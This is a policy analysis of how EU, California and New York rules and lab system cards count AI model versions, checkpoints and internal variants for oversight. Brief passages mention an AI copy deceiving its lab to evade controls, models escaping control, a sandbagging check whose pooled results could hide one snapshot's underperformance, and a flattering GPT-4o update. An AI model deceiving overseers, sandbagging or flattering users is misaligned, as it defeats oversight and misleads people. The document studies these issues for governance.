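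The lab could also merge A and F by averaging their weights, if they had the same architecture. The merged model would then descend from two large pretraining runs. The Commission says how to count the compute in such a case but not which lifecycle the merged model belongs to.

### How the Code of Practice brings the versions back

A list with one entry for A, B, C and E would give an overseer very little information. The missing detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, keeps the broad meaning of "model" but covers the case where one model has many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A company that signs the Code must consider all the versions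 that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the corresponding ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. For the example lab, that would probably mean E, B and C.

The company describes the versions in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. Measure 7.1(3) requires the report to cover versions that are on the market, about to be, or in use, and to explain how their risks and safeguards differ. "Use" includes use by the company itself, so the report must cover E even though no customer ever sees it, and B if staff use it for tests. The report must also describe how the model has helped to develop other models, so the company would have to mention that C wrote text for D, even if D is a separate model with no report of its own.

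B may also come up under Measure 3.5, where the company gives independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one. A backup checkpoint that nobody uses would appear in neither place.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further fine-tuning, new tools or more computing power when the model runs can be grounds if they materially change what the model can do. When the company deliberately makes such a change to a version on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Each update includes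 a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

The timing is looser for a version that only staff use. If the lab trained E for another month and it became much better at breaking into computer systems, the lab would have to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after realising its safety case was in doubt. Staff could be using the stronger E in the meantime.

The Code also has a test similar to the banks' validation test. Appendix 2 lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally, the reference model must have been through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must already have the report. A model released before the Code was published can also serve as the reference. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

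To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially add to the risk. Third, no known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially. The company must justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the new model qualifies, the company can skip some outside evaluation. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

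Samwald and colleagues specify that such comparisons are between single versions, so here the Code does distinguish between sets of weights within one model. With C as the reference, the quantised copy would very likely pass. B would fail because it lacks safeguards, even if its benchmark scores were identical, and E would fail on its scores. The bank test produced much the same divisions, but the Code uses them only to decide how much assessment a version needs, not whether it gets its own entry.

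The Code doesn't define when two sets of weights are different versions, so a company might be able to justify counting a year of weekly changes to C as either one version or fifty.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

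The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may be the most likely way for it to learn of a model that a lab has left out. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents.

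If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says this later deadline covers the model's whole lifecycle. Taken literally, that means a lab that fine-tunes such a model today gets the later deadline for the result, even if the result is much more capable than anything the lab sold in 2025.

### Is the unit too broad?

Counting everything built from one large pretraining run as one model makes it hard for a company to escape a duty by renaming. The slight alterations that worried the America First Policy Institute would not help, because an alteration of any size leaves the company with the same model and duties. Engineers also have less to gain than bank staff did from calling a new version minor, since all versions share an entry. A large pretraining run is also comparatively clear to identify and difficult for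 a lab to deny, because it occupies thousands of processors for weeks.

Distillation weakens this argument somewhat. A lab that cannot get a new model by renaming C may be able to get one by training a student on C's outputs, and so restart the compute count from zero. But generating those outputs takes compute, which limits how far the lab can go before it reaches the threshold.

The bigger problem is that a single entry can conceal the differences an overseer most needs to know about. B and E differ from C in these ways, but neither counts as another model. An overseer who checked only that every large pretraining run had an entry would find the lab's list complete, even if a few insiders had secretly fine-tuned a copy of A to be loyal to them, because the lifecycle rule would not treat their version as a new model. If they used it, it would belong in the Model Report, but only they would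 know to include it. The Code's requirement to keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored might help, if someone outside the group maintained the register.

For now the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk's newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much compute was used. Such checks would make it much harder to hide a run the size of F, but they would do less to reveal a version like B, which took very little compute to make.

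## California and New York: new models, substantially modified versions and internal use

California's law on frontier AI covers the models a lab uses only internally as well as those it releases, but it does not require the lab to list them. The lab must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this and adds a register of companies. California and New York let the lab decide when a version has changed enough to need a report, whereas the European Union traces every version back to a pretraining run.

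### Which models California covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

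The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A variant's total therefore includes the compute used to make the model it came from. The example lab needed only 10^23 FLOP to make B, the helpful-only version, but the law adds this to the 3×10^26 FLOP used to make A. B's total is 3.001×10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model.

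Under SB 53, a student model does not seem to inherit its teacher's training compute. The law does not mention distillation, and the lab trained the student, D, from new weights rather than modifying an earlier model. Training D took 2.7×10^24 FLOP. Even if the lab added the 4×10^24 FLOP that C used to write some of the training text, the total would be less than a tenth of the compute threshold for a frontier model.

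The duties apply to a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, an outsider who uses little compute to fine-tune someone else's published frontier model has no duties. Most of the important duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates. In what follows, the example lab is a large frontier developer.

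### When a lab must publish a report

SB 53 defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The lab could therefore send B to an outside testing company without deploying it.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report covers the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a few practical details such as supported languages. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the document that labs commonly publish with a model to describe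 its testing and behaviour.

New models and substantially modified versions require the same report, so it does not matter which label the lab gives a release. The lab avoids a report only if the modification is not substantial. SB 53 sets no threshold for that, such as a compute figure or benchmark score, and does not specify whether removing a safeguard is enough. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its procedures for managing catastrophic risk and explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified versions, but they do not need a framework, so there may be no stated test for them.

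A self-written test has some force because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and to publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. If the lab's framework promised a report whenever scores on a hacking test rose by a tenth, the state could hold the lab to that promise. A promise to report significant changes in risk, which the law also allows, would give the state little to enforce.

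If the lab updates C every week and compares each update only with the previous week's version, it might never find a substantial modification, even if C became far more capable over the year. SB 53 does not specify which earlier version to compare against. The last version that had its own report would be the obvious choice, and would work much like the British bank supervisors' approach to models that recalibrate themselves.

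### What the state learns about internal models

The public report is required only when a lab deploys a model, so a lab can use a model internally for years without publishing anything about it. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer informs the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

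The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

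SB 53 does not prescribe what a summary must contain, so how much the Office learns about which models exist depends on the lab. One lab might name every model it assessed and describe who uses it, while another might discuss its internal models as a group. A summary of assessments would not cover a model the lab has not assessed. The framework must explain how the lab reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law does not define "extensively".

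SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. A lab would probably break this rule if it called its summary complete while deliberately leaving out its most dangerous internal model, but it might not if it wrote only in general terms. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare them.

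The incident rules are a weak fallback. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but unauthorised access to or modification of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the lab discovered that insiders had secretly fine-tuned a copy of A to be loyal to them, it would not have to report the tampering unless it had already killed or injured someone. The lab might have to report the copy's behaviour if the copy had deceived it to get around its controls. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law also failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI.

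Employees may be a better source. The law protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of its disclosure rules, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an unfamiliar model running might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

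### Counting the example lab's models in California

| Artifact | Compute that SB 53 counts | Public report | Confidential summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, finished weights | 3×10^26 FLOP | None unless the lab releases them | Possible if staff use them |
| A, 199 earlier checkpoints | Up to 2.985×10^26 FLOP | None | None while they are only backups |
| B, the helpful-only version | 3.001×10^26 FLOP | None | Possible if staff use it |
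| C, with its quantised copy | At least 3×10^26 FLOP | Required for C; for the copy, only if the lab considers it substantially modified | Possible if staff use it |
| D, the student | 2.7×10^24 FLOP | None, even if the lab releases it | None |
| E, the research agent | 3.101×10^26 FLOP | None | Likely, if the lab assesses it |
| F, the run stopped early | 1.2×10^26 FLOP | None | None while nobody uses it |

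C is the only one of the lab's 206 sets of weights that certainly needs a public report. The state may also learn about B and E, though not necessarily by name. D, F and the backup checkpoints of A don't have to appear in any document.

The law does not settle whether a checkpoint is a model. If the lab saved A's checkpoints at even intervals, the run passed 10^26 FLOP at the 67th, so 134 of the 200 checkpoints had enough training compute to be frontier models. The question has no practical effect while the checkpoints stay in storage, because neither kind of report covers a model that nobody uses.

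F is in the same position. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a frontier model, and the framework must describe how the lab protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders. But the lab can describe this in detail without mentioning F.

The insiders' loyal copy of A would also be a frontier model, because the compute used to train A counts toward its total. The lab's duty to manage the risks of internal use therefore formally covers the copy, but the staff who write the summaries cannot assess a model they do not know exists.

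### New York's register of companies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the amendments as aligning the act with SB 53. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

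The amended text published by the New York State Senate defines foundation model, frontier model and deployment as SB 53 does. It requires the same public report and also gives no measure for "substantially modified". The example lab's count would therefore be the same for any models within the state's jurisdiction. The act is stricter in some details. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a lab needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

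New York's main addition is the register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it files with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renews at least every two years. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, significant owners and three contact people. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

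None of the listed items identifies or describes the company's models, yet the lab must renew the statement when ownership of "the frontier model" changes. The example lab would appear in the register once, however many frontier models it had. The specific penalty for failing to register would be $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that would make the lab subject to the rule.

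The act is also limited to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would cover C if New Yorkers could use it. It might not cover E if the lab trained and ran E elsewhere and only staff in California used it.

New York's act at least lets the state ask for more. The office decides the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", and it can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use these powers to ask each company for a list of its frontier models, including unreleased ones, without new legislation. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the act's wording is broad.

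New York is still hiring staff for AI oversight. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

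### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the California and New York laws with the EU's rules and with a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that appear, to different degrees, in all four.

One difficulty is unclear scope. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a non-compliant system could not stop internal use. The two state laws cover internal use but don't define "extensively". Staff may come to depend on a research model without the lab having deployed it on any particular day. Kwon and Casper think a sharper line between research and use would be hard to draw, because using a system to help build its successor is both.

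Another gap arises because regulators assess systems at fixed points while the systems keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company has nothing to disclose if it judged each change immaterial. The next quarterly summary may describe the change, but will not include the underlying test data. Internal models can also split into variants that develop separately.

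The third gap is that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist. Users complain about released models and researchers test them, but internal models produce no such signals. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York's register lists companies but not their systems, and neither state has a way to verify what companies report.

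This last gap matters most for a registry, since better definitions will not help if nobody can check whether a lab has followed them. But Kwon and Casper's evidence is the wording of the laws, and they do not claim that any lab has hidden a model. They note that the EU ties detailed reports to putting a model on the market, but in the example lab's case, C's report would still cover E because the EU treats the two as versions of one model. A model with no released relatives, such as F, would be more likely to go unreported.

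They suggest several remedies without choosing among them. A duty could depend on what a system does, such as work the company relies on, or on whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This would cover E regardless of what the lab called it, but regulators would still depend on the lab's description. Requiring assessment once the total computing used to run a model passes a limit would be easier to verify, but the limit might not follow risk closely, because a few insiders could do serious harm with B while using very little computing. Companies could also keep auditable logs of every modification, which is the closest of these ideas to a registry.

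*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single kind of report designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. It recommends that a developer write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in the report that this use is safe. If the lab started using E internally in early January, it would write the report then instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. The institute also wants companies to report indicators of insider threats, mainly to regulators in confidence.

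The guide allows the report to focus, in general, on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This is sensible for a risk report, because a regulator's time is limited and E probably matters more than a dozen weaker tools. But the guide works best for a lab that already has a complete registry, because the lab has to compare all its internal models to know which one to report on, and the report would not show whether it had done so.

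### The case for lighter rules

California's legislators asked for less partly because Newsom had vetoed a stronger frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes that narrowed the successor bill, SB 53, to answer opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with the confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or wanted further amendments.

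Kwon and Casper accept that a rule covering too much could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, which is one argument for a narrower rule. As with audits of every checkpoint, this objection applies more to assessing each set of weights than to listing it.

Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. A competitor could use a list of unreleased models to learn what a lab is about to sell and which approaches it has abandoned. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they must keep the unredacted text for five years. But the state already receives confidential summaries of the risks from a lab's internal models. Adding the models' names and lineage to those summaries would increase the damage from a leak, though probably not by much if they are as informative as they should be.

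When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A law that required labs to list every model without defining "model" would deserve the same criticism, because one lab might file three entries and another two hundred for the same work.

Finally, a quarterly list could be out of date on which variants are in use by the time an official opened it, particularly if the lab fine-tunes its internal models every day. This is much less of a problem for large pretraining runs, which take weeks or months. Old entries also remain useful for as long as the weights exist. F, for example, would be as important to an overseer a year after the lab stopped the run as it was on the day. The risk of stale lists is a reason for the lab to update its own registry continuously and for the state to have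 a right to inspect it.

### Changes under way

California may soon require more than SB 53, which relies on disclosure and sets no particular safety standard. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, after rogue AI incidents caused alarm, the governor ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

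The state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered, which might lead it to recommend a simpler threshold. The required review doesn't cover the meaning of "substantially modified", even though that term determines how many of a lab's versions the public hears about.

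More states could also share what they learn. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. New York's act allows its office to pass summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Officials who received summaries from the same lab in two states could at least check that the summaries described the same models.

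Congress could override both acts, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the states passed their laws after President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which told federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation. For incident reports, each state can let a developer follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead. Neither law allows this for the summaries of internal use.

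## How labs' own documents divide one model into snapshots and versions

No frontier lab has published its internal registry. The best public evidence of how labs count their models is in their system cards and the safety frameworks that California requires large labs to publish. A lab tests several sets of weights for each model it announces and reports most of the results under one name.

### The snapshots behind Claude Opus 4.6

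Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, describes tests on several "snapshots", Anthropic's word for checkpoints. These were multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate, which makes at least five sets of weights.

The tests measured whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. Some snapshots scored higher on the weapons tests, and others on the cyberattack or autonomy tests. Anthropic considered all the snapshots' scores and reported the highest one for each automated weapons test.

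Snapshots of the same model can score differently for several reasons. A safety-trained snapshot may refuse a question about viruses that it could have answered, which counts as a failure. Anthropic used helpful-only snapshots to avoid this problem. Further training can also improve some skills at the expense of others. Scores also vary by chance, because a model's output is partly random and the same weights can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Anthropic therefore ran each snapshot more than once on tests that involve long tasks with tools.

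Chance matters more when a lab reports only the highest score. Suppose five snapshots are equally good and would each get 60% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of five scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high, so the lab would report about 66% for a model whose real ability is 60%. In a safety test, overestimating ability is the safer error. If the highest score is below the level of concern, so are all the others. But the result covers only the snapshots the lab tested, and further training could still raise any of their scores.

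The combined results may also describe a model that does not exist, with one snapshot's skill in biology and another's in hacking. They are still adequate for choosing the protections a release needs. But someone deciding which files to guard most closely would need each snapshot's scores, which a registry could hold.

### Which weights a finding applies to

Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, results in the Opus 4.6 card are for the final snapshot, the one customers use. The main exceptions are the dangerous-capability tests. Trials with human participants take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, which customers never had. In one trial, people with access to that version did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it.

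Anthropic applied the finding to the released model because the two models had comparable scores on automated tests. American bank supervisors recommended a much similar side-by-side comparison for an adjusted model. But Anthropic also reported that its automated tests for the most serious biological risks were largely saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for the tests to rule much out. Two models can both do very well on an easy test and still differ on harder work, so similar scores on the saturated tests would be fairly weak evidence that the models are alike.

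In other cases, Anthropic pooled results from different weights. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots (two partly trained, one final and one helpful-only) and had another model look for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. If each snapshot supplied a quarter of the transcripts and only one snapshot sandbagged, in 4% of its transcripts, the pooled rate would be 1%. An overseer could miss the problem without a breakdown by snapshot.

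The formal decision covered Opus 4.6 as a whole, although the evidence came from several sets of weights. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework, decided that the model needed the protections the company calls AI Safety Level 3. They relied on the release candidates' capabilities and on trends during training.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for two newer products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that is less clear about which snapshots were tested. According to a note in the summary of risk findings, all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But the chapter on chemical and biological weapons explains that human testers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which also produced several of the automated scores. Anthropic may have meant the note to cover less than it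 seems to, but a reader who stopped at the summary would link the human trials to the wrong weights. The earlier snapshot was also an imperfect guide to the model's maximum capability, since it still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks.

The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 handles this better in its tests of online influence campaigns. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own, and separately that the fully trained model continued to refuse. An overseer needs to know both what the model can do and whether it refuses, and these two results apply to different weights.

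Labs can also mix up their models. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". It also removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview because the quotation came from Opus 4.6. These mistakes were minor and Anthropic fixed them quickly. Testing software could prevent most of them by attaching a registry number for the weights to every result.

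### One model with two names, and one name for many models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

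Anthropic also described Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the products that the US government briefly restricted in June, as one underlying model. Fable's reduced capabilities in some fields therefore came from its safeguards.

The two products can perform differently even though their weights are identical. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports a gap of 5.1 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The safeguards against hacking had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A registry that recorded only the weights would not show why the scores differed.

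Fable's safeguards can also change which model answers. When Fable 5 came back on sale in July, users complained that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the weights had not changed, but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An overseer investigating an incident with "Fable" would therefore have to find out which weights produced the answer.

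A name can also stay the same while the weights change, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each involving new fine-tuning. Counting the original, at least six sets of weights had been called GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

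A list of names would count Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as two models, although they share one set of weights, and GPT-4o as one model, although that name has covered at least six sets. OpenAI could undo the April update to GPT-4o because it still had the earlier weights and knew which they were. A registry should therefore keep an entry for weights that an update has replaced, and record the dates on which each product used them.

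Developers who pay to use a model directly often get more precise names. OpenAI has sold fixed versions of GPT-4o with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that customers' software does not change unexpectedly. These dated names are the nearest public equivalent of registry entries, though a date does not show what the lab made the version from.

Both patterns appear in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025. The name GPT-5 covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and smaller versions, with software that chose between the first two for each request. The card also lists "gpt-5-thinking-pro", the reasoning model with more computing power for each answer. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. That would still be true if an earlier model had generated some of the training data.

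Labs also use the word "safeguards" for different things. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, although the introduction explains that Mythos only relaxes some of them. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions around them, while the helpful-only version has different weights. Someone who read only these descriptions could easily confuse Mythos 5.1 with the helpful-only version, and a single registry field for "safeguards" would repeat the confusion. It would be clearer to record refusal training with the weights and filters with the product.

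### When a changed model gets new tests

Labs' safety frameworks contain rules for when a model needs testing, which are another way of deciding when it has changed enough to matter. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine covered when or how often the company would run tests.

Anthropic used to have the most exact rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, and Anthropic estimated it from automated tests in the areas of concern.

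This rule dealt with the problem of many small updates, which California's law leaves unresolved. If five updates in a row each multiplied effective compute by 1.35, none would come close to the threshold alone, but together they would reach 1.35^5, or about 4.5 times. Because each new version was compared with the last fully assessed model, the fifth update would trigger a new assessment.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced regular risk reports. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since 8 July. According to the September card, Anthropic publishes a system card with each release that explains whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. Anthropic may skip expensive work, such as trials with human participants, for models that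 do not advance the capability frontier.

| Framework | What leads to new tests | Versions that only staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements, since the last full assessment | Covered, since the policy applied to training as well as deployment |
| Anthropic, as described in September 2026 | Each release, with judgement about how thorough the tests should be | Regular risk reports cover "all of our models" |
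| OpenAI, version in force in December 2025 | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already dealt with | Important internal agents, if they are a substantial advance in capability |
| Google DeepMind, version in force in December 2025 | Regular tests of its most powerful models, and of any that may be exceptionally more capable | Some large-scale internal uses, once a model reaches certain danger thresholds |

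OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. According to METR, a model that reaches High needs suitable security during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An unreleased model that reaches High but not Critical would therefore be protected against theft, but perhaps only a little against misuse by staff.

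What Anthropic's phrase "all of our models" covers depends on what Anthropic counts as a model. It might include only named releases, or also helpful-only versions and research models. Coverage also depends on each risk report's cutoff date. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July, so a model that staff started using on 16 July might not be covered until the next report unless Anthropic released it sooner.

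Whether a rule covers E, the example lab's research agent, depends on the type of trigger. E's total training compute is only about 3% more than that of A, the original pretraining run, so a rule based on raw compute would not cover it. Anthropic's old rule might have covered E because the estimate of effective compute came from test scores. Otherwise, the six-month rule would eventually have covered it. OpenAI's rule would cover E if somebody at the lab judged it a substantial advance.

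None of the rules in the table is designed to catch B, the helpful-only version. A model that loses its refusals becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable, so a rule based on new capabilities would miss the change. The old bank test of separate validation would catch it.

Outsiders also find it hard to check rules that depend on judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company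 may do more in practice than it promises.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the tests of Mythos 5.2. He thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions about its danger thresholds, but he calls the marginal assessments "a function of vibes" and wants to know what score would have changed the answer. He also disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating research.

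Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a fixed score can stop being informative. Opus 4.6, for example, had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, and Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its staff. But a lab can still record what it compared and why it decided a version needed no new tests. Anthropic's own proposal for federal legislation does not resolve the vagueness, because it would have labs update a system card when they have "substantially modified" a model, the same phrase that California and New York left undefined.

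### Who can use helpful-only versions

System cards show that labs make helpful-only versions of their models and sometimes keep them to use as tools. In the Opus 4.6 card, for example, Anthropic reports that a version it calls "Claude Opus 4.5 Helpful-Only" conducted and scored about 2,400 test conversations with each model it compared.

A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed safeguards for models in broad internal use. One option was to give only staff with a legitimate research need access to helpful-only models, and only for a limited time. Another was to log all staff inputs and model outputs and keep the logs for at least 30 days.

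The July answers cover Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab now called Z.ai, chose both options and three others, including analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity. xAI chose only logging. OpenAI chose none and referred to its framework, under which models at the Critical threshold would need extra safeguards during development. It said it had no such models.

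By November, the Future of Life Institute had answers from five companies. OpenAI gave the same answer as before. Google DeepMind said its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use, and did not choose either option. Among xAI, Z.ai and Anthropic, at least two reported restricting access to helpful-only models and at least one reported keeping logs. The institute also graded Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not answered by then.

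OpenAI also stated that outside testers finished their safety tests only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

These answers are a year old, and the institute relied on what the companies told it. A company that did not choose an option may still have the safeguard. Even so, two of the largest labs did not give a plain yes or no on whether they restrict access to the versions a malicious insider would most want.

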